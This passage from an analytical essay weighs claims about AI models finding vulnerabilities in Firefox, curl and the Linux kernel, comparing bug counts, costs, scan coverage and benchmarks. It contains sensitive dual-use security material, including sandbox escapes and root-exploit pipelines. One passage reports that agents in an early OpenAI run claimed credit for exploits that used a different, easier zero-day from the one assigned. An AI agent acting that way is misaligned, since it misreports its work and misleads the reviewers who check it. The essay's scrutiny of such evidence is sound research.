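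Mozilla's sample reports show the uneven fuzzing coverage it admits to. To reproduce one bug, the model had to imitate a malicious DNS server, which translates website names into addresses. Another bug appeared only after a user made a choice in the colour picker. Normal automated tests can't do that, so the model changed Firefox's code to simulate it. A fuzzer that feeds odd web pages to the browser would be unlikely to create either situation, however long it ran. Another flaw had been present for 20 years in Firefox's code for XSLT, an old language for transforming documents.

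However, one of the sample bugs was in the code that compiles WebAssembly, a fast format for programs in web pages. Mozilla says its own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed that code extensively. Like the FFmpeg bug, this bug is much better evidence of what the new method adds than a bug in code that fuzzers seldom reach.

The sandbox is the main example of the second kind of hardening. It makes each bug less valuable, because an attacker needs at least one more flaw to escape it, but it doesn't change the number of bugs in the code.

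A sandbox can even increase the number of vulnerabilities counted. A flaw that lets a compromised web page process take over the rest of the browser is a vulnerability only because the sandbox separates the two. Without a sandbox, an attacker who controlled that process would already have that access, so nobody would report a separate flaw. Part of Firefox's high count therefore comes from having more defences to test than a simpler program.

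Other defences do lower the count. Several researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit behaviour. Mozilla responded by locking these templates by default in the privileged process, which blocked the whole approach instead of fixing one bug at a time. Its engineers found many attempts to escape this way in the logs of the AI searches, and the change had stopped all of them. A headline count omits these failed attempts, although they are good evidence of how well a target resists attack.

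### Mozilla's assessment

Mozilla wrote in April that, for a hardened target, "just one such bug would have been red-alert in 2025". That can't be literally true of most of the 271 bugs. Even by Anthropic's narrower count, Mozilla fixed more than 70 high-severity vulnerabilities in 2025, or over one a week, and 91 of the 271 were only moderate or low severity. Perhaps Mozilla meant the worst of them, such as the sandbox escapes. But the volume was extraordinary. Mozilla fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

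Mozilla also said that it had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and Mythos can't, and that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs the model found. But Mozilla had far too few such researchers to find them all. So by Mozilla's account, the advance was in thoroughness and cost, and the 271 bugs are not evidence that the model can find kinds of bugs beyond human ability.

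Under Schneier's post about the announcement, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, a commenter called Ismar asked how many of the 271 could be exploited by anyone other than the few governments already able to do so. Mozilla has no figure, because it generally doesn't build attacks to find out. Anthropic's tests on the January bugs offer only a partial answer. Opus 4.6's two successful attacks worked only in a test environment without the sandbox. Mythos's 181 successes were also against the JavaScript engine alone, and several may involve the same bug, because the figure counts successful attempts. Schneier mostly sided with Mozilla, agreeing that the technology favours defenders if they can get patches to users quickly.

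Mozilla's boldest claim was that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. By May its engineers wrote more cautiously that they hadn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. For Firefox 151, released on 19 May, Mozilla (2026) credits outside researchers with several high-severity flaws, including a sandbox escape in the Android version. For Firefox 155, released on 1 September, Mozilla (2026) credits one researcher, Yaqoub Aldurayhim, with two more sandbox escapes. Some of these flaws may be in new code, and the people who reported them may have used AI too. But together with GPT-6 Cyber's 81, they make it very unlikely that Mythos had found nearly all of Firefox's serious bugs in April.

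## curl searched repeatedly by different tools

curl is much easier to study than Firefox because it has a separate record for each flaw, giving the finder and the first affected version. Mozilla groups its records, which makes it hard to tell when a particular Firefox bug entered the code and who found it. curl is also small enough that a single search can plausibly cover all of its code.

### The record from 2025 to November 2026

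AI tools had already reviewed curl extensively by May 2026. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* names AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security as the main ones. They led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Stenberg thought "probably a dozen or more" of the findings had become CVE records, roughly one for every twenty fixes. The project had also fuzzed its code for years and constantly ran conventional static analysers.

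The report from the Mythos scan arrived on 6 May. It described about twenty bugs, including five claimed vulnerabilities, and curl's security team accepted one of the five. The number of vulnerabilities that curl published then rose sharply.

| Release | Date in 2026 | curl vulnerabilities published | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.20.0 | April | 8 | Last release before the Mythos scan |
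| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 | Includes the one from Mythos |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 9 | Team accepted no reports in July |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 24 | Team moved the release forward because of one serious flaw |

The June figure was a record for one release, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, feared that curl would break the record again. It did in October, with 24 vulnerabilities, according to *curl 8.23.0*. Stenberg had announced 22 a week earlier. The difference may be two vulnerabilities in the final count that the September release had already fixed.

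The count fell from 18 to 9 in September largely because the exhausted maintainers had closed the project to vulnerability reports for all of July, a break that Stenberg calls the "summer of bliss". Someone who saw only the two numbers could easily have concluded that curl was running out of bugs.

The serious flaw in October was curl's first of "high" severity since 2023. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for scanning important open-source projects, and reported it on 15 September. At the end of October, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in the service. The first email, on 5 November, listed 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs.

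In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg gives the team's initial verdict on the 45 findings. The team confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and decided three weren't bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

### The depletion objection

In May, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that "this setup" found more or better bugs than earlier tools had, but said the model might be slightly better, and perhaps much better on other code. He also predicted that any project that had never used AI tools would probably find a huge number of flaws with Mythos or many of its rivals.

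The strongest objection to Stenberg's conclusion is that the bugs AI tools can find had already been removed after earlier AI scans. If so, even an excellent model would have found very little in curl, and Mythos's low count is almost no evidence of its ability. Stenberg had made much of this argument himself. AISLE has made a similar point, telling SecurityWeek that it was no surprise Mythos found only one curl bug. AISLE had done some of the earlier scanning, so this explanation makes its own product look good, though it could still be true.

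Later finds can be used to test this objection. If few findable bugs were left on 6 May, other people should not have gone on to find many bugs that were already in the code by then.

### What the May scan missed

curl (2026) lists every published flaw that affects version 8.8.0, which came out in May 2024. An autumn flaw on this list had been in the code for about two years when Mythos scanned it.

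| | September | October | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities published | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Already present in 8.8.0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Introduced after 8.8.0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

So the May scan missed at least 20 of the 33. The oldest of them dates from version 7.10.8, released in 2003.

The other 13 include the high-severity flaw. Some may be in code that developers wrote after the scan, so Mythos could not have found them. But 8.8.0 came out almost two years before the scan and 8.22.0 only four months after it, so most of the 13 were probably in the code Mythos scanned. According to curl's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), one of June's flaws first appeared in version 8.11.1, which came out after 8.8.0 but well over a year before the scan.

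Nearly all of June's 18 vulnerabilities must also have been in the code on 6 May, because version 8.20.0 had come out only a week earlier. An outside researcher reported one of them on 13 May, a week after the Mythos report (curl, 2026). With all 18 included, the scan had about 38 vulnerabilities to find and reported one.

The scan seems to have examined the relevant code, since several of the flaws it missed are in areas its report lists as covered.

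| Area the scan's report lists as covered | Flaw published in the autumn | First affected version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor protocols | A TFTP server could make curl send data during a download | 7.15.0 |
| FTP | Leftover internal settings after a failed directory listing | 7.21.0 |
| HTTP/2 | Use of freed memory in server push | 7.44.0 |
| Certificate checks | Bypass of a pinned key when using OpenSSL | 7.45.0 |
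| Connection reuse | One user's request could go over another user's connection | 7.64.1 |
| Command-line tool | No check of the host's identity after a redirect to SFTP | 7.81.0 |

The report also stated that it had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities and attributed this to curl's careful coding, but at least three of the 20 flaws it missed are memory errors.

The simple form of the depletion objection is wrong, because other searchers found plenty of remaining bugs within about five months.

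AISLE's earlier scans of curl missed many flaws that AISLE found later. curl credits two AISLE employees with finding 14 of the 20 old flaws, and SecurityWeek lists six more AISLE finds from the June release. AISLE's analyser may have improved since the earlier scans, or it may find different bugs each time it runs.

A weaker version of the objection is more plausible. The earlier tools may have removed the easy bugs and left many that any one search was unlikely to find. In early June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week on curl's source code in cooperation with OpenAI. The engineer reported 22 issues, of which the curl team had confirmed one as a vulnerability at the time of writing, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The Mythos scan had almost the same result, with a different company's expert and presumably a different model.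 So one confirmed vulnerability may have been a normal result for a single competent search of curl that spring.

Serious flaws in the old code also look scarce. Of the 20 flaws that the scan missed, the curl project rates 19 "low" and one "medium", and the only flaw rated "high" that autumn is in newer code. This evidence is only suggestive, because June's release included some older flaws rated "medium".

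### Other reasons for the autumn's finds

Later searches probably found more partly because people used the models differently. In the May Mythos scan, which one person directed, subagents read files in parallel and the main session checked each candidate by rereading the source. OSS Scanner's reports came with reproducers, small programs or scripts that trigger the bug. Running the code makes it easier to confirm flaws that depend on an unusual sequence of operations, as many of curl's recent ones do.

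The scan may also have found fewer flaws because curl's reputation led it to search some code less thoroughly. Its report began by saying that finding anything in the most heavily used parts was "unlikely", since curl is among the most fuzzed and audited C programs. Stenberg thought the report was correct to find no problems in those parts, and most of the autumn's flaws involve less common features.

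We can't credit the improvement to a newer model, because Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has officially said which model OSS Scanner uses. He also doesn't know how often it rescans a project.

Repetition alone could explain much of the difference. Finding one of 38 bugs is a rate of about 2.6% per bug. Ten independent scans at that rate would together find about nine of the bugs. Real scans overlap more in what they find, but even partly independent scans would together find more than a single scan would.

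Many more people were also searching. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, curl was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day in June. By autumn, he was reporting that the project had received hundreds within a few months, all involving AI. The project had ended its bug bounty in January, so money from curl wasn't the attraction, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*. He adds that each new set of fixes prompts people to look for similar mistakes, so one published flaw can lead to the discovery of several more.

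However, one company, AISLE, kept returning to curl and is credited with 14 of the 20 old flaws. Six other parties are credited with one each. The credits somewhat understate how much other searchers found, since they usually leave out people who report a flaw after somebody else has.

Changes in the severity rules can't explain the rise, because curl made them stricter. That lowers the number of confirmed vulnerabilities.

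### When a bug counts as a vulnerability

The stricter rules matter a great deal for the November result. Of the 45 claims, 41 described a real problem in curl, but the team accepted only five as vulnerabilities. It classed 80% as ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% for vulnerability reports earlier in the year. *curl on OSS-Scanner* concludes that the reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The team had decided to reject more of the unlikely cases it would once have rated "low". If it had accepted a quarter of the 36 ordinary bugs under its old standard, the scanner would have had 14 confirmed vulnerabilities instead of five.

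Two bugs involving dots in website names show how small the difference can be between a bug that gets a CVE record and one that doesn't. In one, a dot at the end of a name let a site set cookies that curl would send to unrelated sites. The curl team rated this a low-severity vulnerability and published a CVE record. In the other, a dot at the start of a name made curl accept a certificate it should have rejected. In practice, an attack would have required someone with privileges on the victim's machine, so the team fixed the bug without issuing a record.

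The person who reported the second bug appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE contacted curl about the case in February, May and June 2026 before agreeing with the team. The maintainers can't stop issuing records for minor vulnerabilities, because if they refused one for a genuine vulnerability, the reporter could appeal and somebody else would issue it. Stenberg resists the most far-fetched cases because curl has around thirty billion installations, so every record creates work for security teams worldwide.

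He describes the possible combinations of curl's options and protocols as almost infinite, and says AI tools will keep trying them. Many of these sequences do something unexpected but are unlikely to occur in real use. When tools are mostly finding cases like these, the count of minor vulnerabilities depends heavily on what the maintainers accept as a vulnerability. Two scanners can be compared fairly only if the same people judge both sets of reports by the same standard, and curl's standard changed between May and November.

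Since 26 October, curl has also handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, so outsiders can check its issue tracker to see whether a scanner's finding was already known.

### What one near-empty scan can support

The later discoveries strongly suggest that curl still had many vulnerabilities when it was scanned, and that the scan had a small chance of finding each one.

They also allow a rough estimate of how thorough the scan was. Suppose the code had 38 vulnerabilities and the scan had the same independent chance of finding each. If that chance were 12%, the scan would have found one or none only about 5% of the time, so the true chance was probably lower. These assumptions are crude, since some bugs are much harder to find than others, but the scan does not seem thorough.

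This estimate applies to one use of the model on one program. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes that spring came from the same model in a purpose-built system. Stenberg's statement that he saw no evidence of this setup outperforming the earlier tools was a fair reading of the result, but the scan was too little evidence for his broader verdict that the excitement was mostly marketing.

Nor was the near-empty report good evidence that curl was secure. Anyone who took it that way would have overlooked about 37 vulnerabilities.

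Someone with access to Mythos could now run a much better test by scanning the May version of curl several times with a stated budget and counting how many of the 38 known flaws each scan finds. The model is older than the published fixes, so it can't have memorised most of them. If ten scans together found 25 flaws, the problem in May was mostly too little effort. If every scan found the same one or two, the more likely limit would be the model or the way it was used.

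### AI scans as part of the audit history

The May report cited OSS-Fuzz, two static analysers and several paid audits to support its low expectations. Its summary of curl's history didn't mention the AI scans that had led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year. Those scans are probably the most relevant part of the history for another AI tool, because the fixes removed the kind of bug that such tools find most easily.

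A description such as "heavily fuzzed and audited" fit curl equally well in the summer of 2025 and in November 2026, but AI-assisted searchers found hundreds of bugs in it between those dates. A scanner that starts now searches different code from what AISLE first searched, so comparing their bug counts would favour AISLE.

curl's list of CVE records gives only a faint picture of this change, since the first AI tools produced roughly twenty fixes for every record. A useful history would also list the ordinary bugs that each scan found, the version it searched and the date. The version matters because the code keeps changing, with 476 commits in the six weeks before the October release alone.

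A history of AI scans of curl should include the disappointing ones. Without Stenberg's accounts of the Mythos scan and the week with OpenAI, curl's record for 2026 would look like an almost unbroken run of successful AI searches. Even when disappointing scans are included, a long list of scans is weak evidence that code is nearly free of bugs. Three AI tools had searched curl by May, but at least 20 flaws that were already two years old had still not been reported.

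## Choosing which parts of the Linux kernel to search

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on Android phones and most cloud servers. It has more than 40 million lines of code, over 200 times as many as curl. A single scan can plausibly cover all of curl, but anyone searching the kernel has to choose which parts to scan. Those parts can differ in maturity as much as separate projects do.

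On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that one run of an unnamed model had found 948 flaws in the kernel. Each flaw lets someone who can run programs on a machine as an ordinary user gain root access, which is full control of the machine. ITPro identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which also found the 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox.

### From 40 million lines to 948 flaws

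OpenAI ran the search in mid-October, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*. One group of AI agents picked the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach. A second group read these parts and listed possible bugs within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each bug in a virtual machine, built exploits for the most promising ones and wrote patches.

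ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* gives how much code was selected. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* gives how many flaws seemed to allow root access before the agents built exploits.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines in the kernel | Over 40 million | – |
| Lines selected | 2.8 million, in 5,034 targets | 7% |
| Candidate bugs | 2,308 | – |
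| Bugs reproduced | 1,724 | 75% |
| Bugs that seemed to allow root access | 1,238 | 72% |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | 94% |
| Distinct flaws | 948 | 81% |

The agents failed to reproduce 584 candidates. Punto Informatico calls these false positives, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that the model's analysis was wrong in only 3% of them, or about 18. Some of the rest may need hardware or a configuration that the virtual machines lacked. If so, the count overrepresents code that is easy to test.

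The run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's API prices, or about $1,280 per distinct flaw. The agents found about 339 flaws per million lines searched. Dividing the number of flaws by the line count of the whole kernel gives fewer than 24 per million, but that rate is a poor guide to the other 93% of the code, which the agents didn't audit.

These figures give a much better denominator than AISLE published for OpenSSL or Anthropic for FreeBSD. They still leave out staff time, which must have been considerable because OpenAI's researchers review every exploit and patch before sending it to the maintainers. The cost also covers only this run, not the earlier ones OpenAI made while developing the system.

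In one early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check. Without that check, an agent could get credit for a hard bug by exploiting an easy one nearby. These 20 cases also suggest that the code the agents were attacking had many flaws.

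OpenAI had run an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Linux in July. ENTER.CO reports that this run produced 166 root exploits for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October run produced 5.7 times as many exploits for 2.4 times as much money, so the number of exploits per dollar rose about 2.4-fold. A better model or a better choice of code to search could explain that rise. Outsiders would need to know whether both runs covered the same parts of the kernel to distinguish between these explanations.

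### Core code, old drivers and rarely used protocols

Google's syzbot does for the kernel roughly what OSS-Fuzz does for other open-source projects. It continuously fuzzes the main versions of the kernel and emails reports of the bugs it finds to the developers. It fuzzes mostly by making long sequences of system calls, the requests that ordinary programs send to the kernel, and relies on descriptions of those calls to produce sensible ones. These descriptions play much the same role as a harness, because syzbot seldom gets far into code that they don't cover.

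Core code, such as the parts that manage memory and open files, runs on every Linux machine. Many developers read it, and syzbot can reach much of it easily. In the yield model, n is large for this code, and q is fairly high for bugs that cause a crash. Finding a previously unknown flaw here is good evidence that the finder can do something earlier searchers couldn't, unless a developer introduced the flaw recently.

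Old drivers, by contrast, get little testing. A fuzzer in a virtual machine usually can't run a driver properly without the device it controls or a simulation of that device. Few people still own the hardware, so ordinary use doesn't expose the bugs either. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, many recent AI finds are low-priority flaws in obscure driver code. In April, the developer Andrew Lunn proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for ISA- and PCMCIA-era hardware. These drivers had needed little attention until AI tools and fuzzers began finding defects in them.

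Rarely used protocols fall between the two. An ordinary program can often make the kernel load one by asking for a connection of that type, so the code can be attacked even on machines whose owners have never heard of it. Syzbot can fuzz such code if somebody has written the descriptions, but few developers know it well. One example is AF_ALG, an interface to the kernel's encryption functions that few programs need but distributions can ship switched on.

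OpenAI's agents chose code that ordinary users can reach, which should exclude most drivers for obsolete devices. That makes the 948 flaws more relevant to security than 948 flaws in old drivers would be. But reachable code could include rarely used protocols as well as core code.

The accounts by Help Net Security, ENTER.CO and ITPro leave out how many flaws were in each subsystem, how old the faulty code was, how many flaws were in features available by default, and how many were in code that syzbot had covered.

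How the flaws were distributed could greatly affect how to interpret the total. In Kim and colleagues' Windows tests, a quarter of the components accounted for three-quarters of the bugs. If a quarter of the 2.8 million lines held three-quarters of the 948 flaws, that quarter would have about 1,020 flaws per million lines and the rest about 113. That concentration might mean the model had found a few neglected areas. An even spread would suggest that it could find serious flaws almost anywhere in the code it searched, including the best-tested parts.

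Outsiders should be able to work out much of this as fixes become public. A kernel fix shows which files it changes and often identifies the earlier change that introduced the bug. Syzbot's coverage reports are public, so researchers could also check whether syzbot had been running the faulty lines. They would still need OpenAI to list the fixes that came from this run.

### The latest kernel on a stock distribution

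OpenAI searched the latest kernel and tested its exploits on unmodified desktop systems from a common distribution, with the standard protections on. Using the latest kernel ruled out bugs that developers had already fixed. An old version would have contained hundreds of published flaws that a model could have rediscovered or memorised.

However, the latest kernel contains the newest code, which people have had the least time to search. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes the target as a development version from mid-October, so some of the flaws may never have reached a finished release. If the kernel resembles long-enrolled OSS-Fuzz projects, where most reports concern recent changes, many of the 948 could be recent mistakes rather than old bugs that years of searching had missed.

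The stock distribution rules out flaws that work only if somebody has switched off the defences or enabled an unusual option. But a desktop system supports many devices, file systems and protocols, so it exposes more code than a stripped-down server does. Exposure also depends heavily on whether ordinary users can create user namespaces, isolated environments in which a user can act as administrator and reach kernel code that normally only a real administrator can use. Distributions differ in how far they restrict this, and Help Net Security doesn't name the one OpenAI used. Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model* doesn't settle what an ordinary user should be able to reach either, because it leaves some of those decisions to administrators and doesn't cover what user namespaces make possible.

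OpenAI also tested its system on a version of the kernel for which there is better evidence of earlier searching. Google's kernelCTF programme pays people to break into a hardened kernel with a reduced attack surface. On an adapted version of it, the system produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. That's only about a fifth more than the average in the main run, even though bounty hunters already had good reason to search this code.

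The costs may not be quite comparable. The 21 exploits may include several for the same flaw, and the main run's average includes flaws that the agents found after the easiest were gone. Even so, the kernelCTF result is probably better evidence of the system's ability than the total of 948. The programme had accepted 26 confirmed zero-day exploits of this kind in 2026, so OpenAI's system produced nearly as many in under five days as all the participants had in most of a year. But Google hadn't accepted the 21, and its judges might reject some.

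### Flaws that maintainers already knew about

By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, ten days after the run began, kernel developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and had patches waiting for another 43. People were reporting and publicly discussing 299 more. These 403 flaws made up 43% of the total.

Help Net Security presents these numbers as a sign of how quickly maintainers respond, whereas TechRadar takes the early fixes to mean that not all the flaws were new. Neither says how many of the 403 reports came from OpenAI. The number of zero-days could be as low as 545, if other people made all those reports before OpenAI's agents found the flaws, or as high as 948, if OpenAI made them all itself.

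If other searchers had independently found anything close to 43% of OpenAI's flaws, the kernel bugs that current AI tools can find would be much scarcer than suggested by RAND's estimate that 5.7% of bugs are rediscovered each year, unless everyone was using similar models on the same parts of the kernel.

Syzbot is another possible source of duplicates. Its public dashboard includes crashes that it has reported but developers haven't yet fixed, and an AI agent could find the cause of one without knowing about the report. Explaining the crash and showing that it was dangerous would still be useful, but the maintainers would already have had a report of the bug.

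### Heelan's search of ksmbd

OpenAI let its agents choose 2.8 million lines, but a person chose the code for an earlier and much smaller search. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Sean Heelan described finding a zero-day in ksmbd with OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. Ksmbd lets other computers read and write a machine's files over a network using the SMB3 protocol, and it has been part of the kernel only since 2021. Heelan had been auditing it himself and had already found several bugs.

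He used one of those bugs, in the code that handles Kerberos logins, to test the model. He gave o3 the relevant code through the ordinary API, without tools or an agent system, and repeated the test 100 times. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that o3 found the bug in 8 runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found it.

Those runs used about 3,300 lines of code, which Heelan had selected because he knew where the bug was. He then gave o3 the code for all the SMB commands, about 12,000 lines, and its success rate on the same bug fell from 8 in 100 to 1 in 100. But in the output of these larger runs, he noticed a report of the zero-day, a similar bug he hadn't known about. The code that logs a user off could free memory while another connection was still using it.

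The choice of code greatly affected how much computing the search needed. With an 8% chance per run, 28 runs give a 90% chance of finding the known bug. With a 1% chance, it takes about 230 runs, each of which reads nearly four times as much code. Splitting OpenAI's 2.8 million lines into pieces of 12,000 gives about 233 pieces, so a similar search at 230 runs per piece would need more than 50,000 runs. That was hardly practical with o3, but Heelan's knowledge of ksmbd let him search only about 0.03% of the kernel.

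So his result shows that o3 could recognise a subtle error involving two connections at once, but not that it could have found the error in the kernel as a whole. Fuzzers often miss this kind of error because it depends on timing. Ksmbd was also a promising place to look, because it was young and had a record of recent bugs. Syzbot usually makes system calls from a local program, which is poorly suited to testing a server that takes its input from other machines.

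Ksmbd still had serious flaws after Heelan's search. *getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two that a team of AI agents found in 2026. In both, one request uses up most of the space for a reply and the next writes past the end of it. An attacker could trigger them over the network without a password if the server allowed guests. As in curl, one AI search had not come close to finding every flaw, even though it involved a hundred runs on 12,000 lines of code.

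Other finds from 2026 were spread more widely across the kernel. daily.dev's *claude code used to find remotely exploitable linux kernel vulnerability* reports five confirmed flaws in ksmbd, io_uring (the newer input-output interface), futex (a locking mechanism that most multithreaded programs rely on), and the NFS file-sharing code. The headline flaw had been in the kernel for 23 years. Five flaws across such different components are better evidence of a general ability than five in ksmbd would have been.

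### Patches and CVE records

OpenAI's count of 948 depends on its rule for deciding when two exploits use the same flaw. Hardwareluxx reports that OpenAI grouped the 1,169 exploits by patch, so exploits that needed the same fix counted once. Kim and colleagues' rule is similar.

However, in OpenAI's system the model also wrote the patches. If those patches tended to be narrow, one repeated mistake could have counted as several flaws. TechRadar quotes OpenAI as saying it told the model to look for variants of each bug so that the patch would be complete, which should reduce this problem. The kernel's maintainers may still divide the fixes differently.

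The number of CVE records would be a worse measure. The kernel project has issued its own records since February 2024, and it assigns one to almost any bug fix that might affect security. It reasons that nearly any kernel bug could be exploitable, and that developers often can't tell when they fix it. Tom's Hardware reports that the number of records per release rose from roughly 500 in much of the Linux 6 series to more than 1,500 for Linux 7.2, and attributes the rise mainly to people searching with AI.

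A kernel CVE record therefore doesn't show that anyone could use the bug in an attack, whereas each of OpenAI's 948 flaws came with a working root exploit. OpenAI chose a stricter standard than it needed to. It could have reported its 1,724 reproduced bugs instead, and ITPro's headline did refer to "thousands" of vulnerabilities. The kernel's practice is also nearly the reverse of Mozilla's, which groups bugs into shared records. Anyone comparing AI systems by CVE records could make almost any system look better by running it on Linux instead of Firefox.

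### Bounty prices as a measure of difficulty

Help Net Security reports that the hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a Linux root exploit, and that another contest, TyphoonPWN, has paid $70,000. At those prices, OpenAI estimates that its 948 exploits might be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, or 16 to 55 times what the run cost.

These prices partly reflect difficulty, since contests wouldn't have needed to offer so much if many people could easily find and exploit such flaws. But they also depend on what the buyer wants and how many sellers there are. The $8,000 Microsoft award that Kim and colleagues used for comparable Windows flaws is less than an eighth of the TyphoonPWN price, though Linux flaws are unlikely to be that much harder to find.

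More importantly, contests set those prices when they expected only a handful of exploits. The 948 exploits are 36 times the number kernelCTF had accepted in 2026. OpenAI estimates that Google would pay about $1.5 million for its 21 kernelCTF exploits, or roughly $71,000 each. At that rate, Google would have paid about $1.9 million for the 26 accepted exploits. If it split the same budget equally among those 26 and the other 948, each would earn about $1,900. That is still slightly more than OpenAI's cost per flaw, but the total payout would be $1.9 million, far below $66 million.

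The old prices mostly reflected a shortage of people who could do this work. OpenAI's run suggests that the flaws were fairly common, at least in the code it selected, so a high price for one exploit doesn't show that each of the 948 was hard to find. OpenAI more carefully concludes that its system "was net profitable at the time of this research", which leaves room for prices to fall.

The exploits provide some better evidence of skill. In a sample of 166, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that neither they nor the outside kernel specialists they consulted had seen before. Inventing a new technique is difficult even if the underlying bug was easy to find. OpenAI has withheld the details for safety reasons, so other researchers can't yet judge how new the techniques are.

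### The maintainers' response

Kernel maintainers were struggling with AI reports well before OpenAI's run. Daily.dev reports that the kernel's security mailing list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and that more of them were now legitimate. At a conference in May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds was glad the bugs would get fixed and hoped the problems were temporary, according to Root.cz's *Linus Torvalds a hledání chyb pomocí AI*. Developers now give lower priority to "drive-by" reports, including those from people who don't answer questions afterwards.

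Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, wrote during work on Linux 7.3 that "we are completely overwhelmed". He estimated that a third to a half of 648 networking patches were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications prompted by AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, has found bugs with AI-assisted fuzzing but has barred patches written by language models from the kernel's staging area, except for legitimate security fixes.

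The maintainers have also begun removing code that isn't worth maintaining. Linux 7.3 drops some old SGI and IBM drivers. Developers also removed the driver for FreeVxFS, an old file system, after its maintainer said it now mostly gave automated bug checkers something to find. Deleting a driver removes all its bugs, including those nobody has found, so a later AI search of the kernel could find fewer bugs even if maintainers hadn't fixed any more.

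OpenAI reported its most serious findings first, as the kernel community had suggested, and had sent hundreds of reports and patches by early November. On 8 November, four days after OpenAI's announcement, Torvalds mentioned "various AI fixes" in his weekly update, referring to AI fixes in general. He said fixes now seemed to be arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". OpenAI still had more reports to send.

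## Testing on a fixed set of projects

OpenAI's agents chose which 7% of the Linux kernel to search, and searchers also picked most of the other targets discussed so far. Researchers can keep results from influencing the choice of targets by fixing the list before the search and reporting the result for each target, including those where the system found nothing. They can also use a fixed rule to draw the list, such as taking 100 projects at random from OSS-Fuzz, which covers more than 1,300 according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*.

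With a fixed list of projects, a report on the weak finder described earlier would have to cover all ten searches instead of only the best one. It would show about eight bugs in ten projects, which is the finder's true yield.

### Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz projects

Anthropic regularly tests its models on roughly 1,000 repositories from OSS-Fuzz. These repositories have about 7,000 entry points, and Carlini and colleagues report results from one run per model on each entry point. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can produce on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to full control of what the program does next at tier 5.

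| Crash tier | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 250 to 275 (3.6% to 3.9% of runs) | 595 (8.5%) |
| 3 and 4 | 1 (0.01%) | "A handful" |
| 5 | None reported | 10 (0.14%) |

The older models' total in the first row is the sum of their 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1 and about 100 at tier 2. If the tier 1 figure already includes the crashes that reached tier 2, their total is 150 to 175. So Mythos produced between two and four times as many tier 1 and tier 2 crashes as the older models.

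This is much better evidence of a difference between models than the counts of 22 and 271 Firefox vulnerabilities, because the models were tested on the same list of projects with the same number of runs. If the runs were independent, chance would typically move the gap by about 30 crashes, but the actual gap is at least 320. The runs aren't fully independent, because entry points in one repository share code, but that is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The test can't distinguish Sonnet 4.6 from Opus 4.6, whose tier 1 results differ by at most 25.

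The gap is wider in the upper tiers, where each older model produced one crash and Mythos produced more than ten. This resembles the yield model's worked example, in which the finders differed mainly on hard bugs. But upper-tier results depend on skill at exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

The test counts crashes, which aren't the same as zero-days, because several entry points can lead to the same flaw and OSS-Fuzz may already have reported some of the crashes. Carlini and colleagues also give only totals, which don't show how the crashes are spread across repositories. The 595 crashes average 0.6 per repository, but each repository has seven entry points, so fewer than 100 repositories could have produced them all.

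Carlini and colleagues say they turned to finding zero-days in real software because Mythos "mostly saturates" benchmarks like this one. The saturation claim is hard to accept for this test, since Mythos reached the top tier on only ten entry points. Few of the others may contain a flaw that would let a model reach that tier, but nobody knows. With targets such as OpenBSD, Anthropic found bugs it could explain in detail but no longer had a clear denominator for calculating a success rate.

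### Accidental zero-days in CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 OSS-Fuzz projects. The agent gets a description of one flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw, crashing the old version but not the fixed one.

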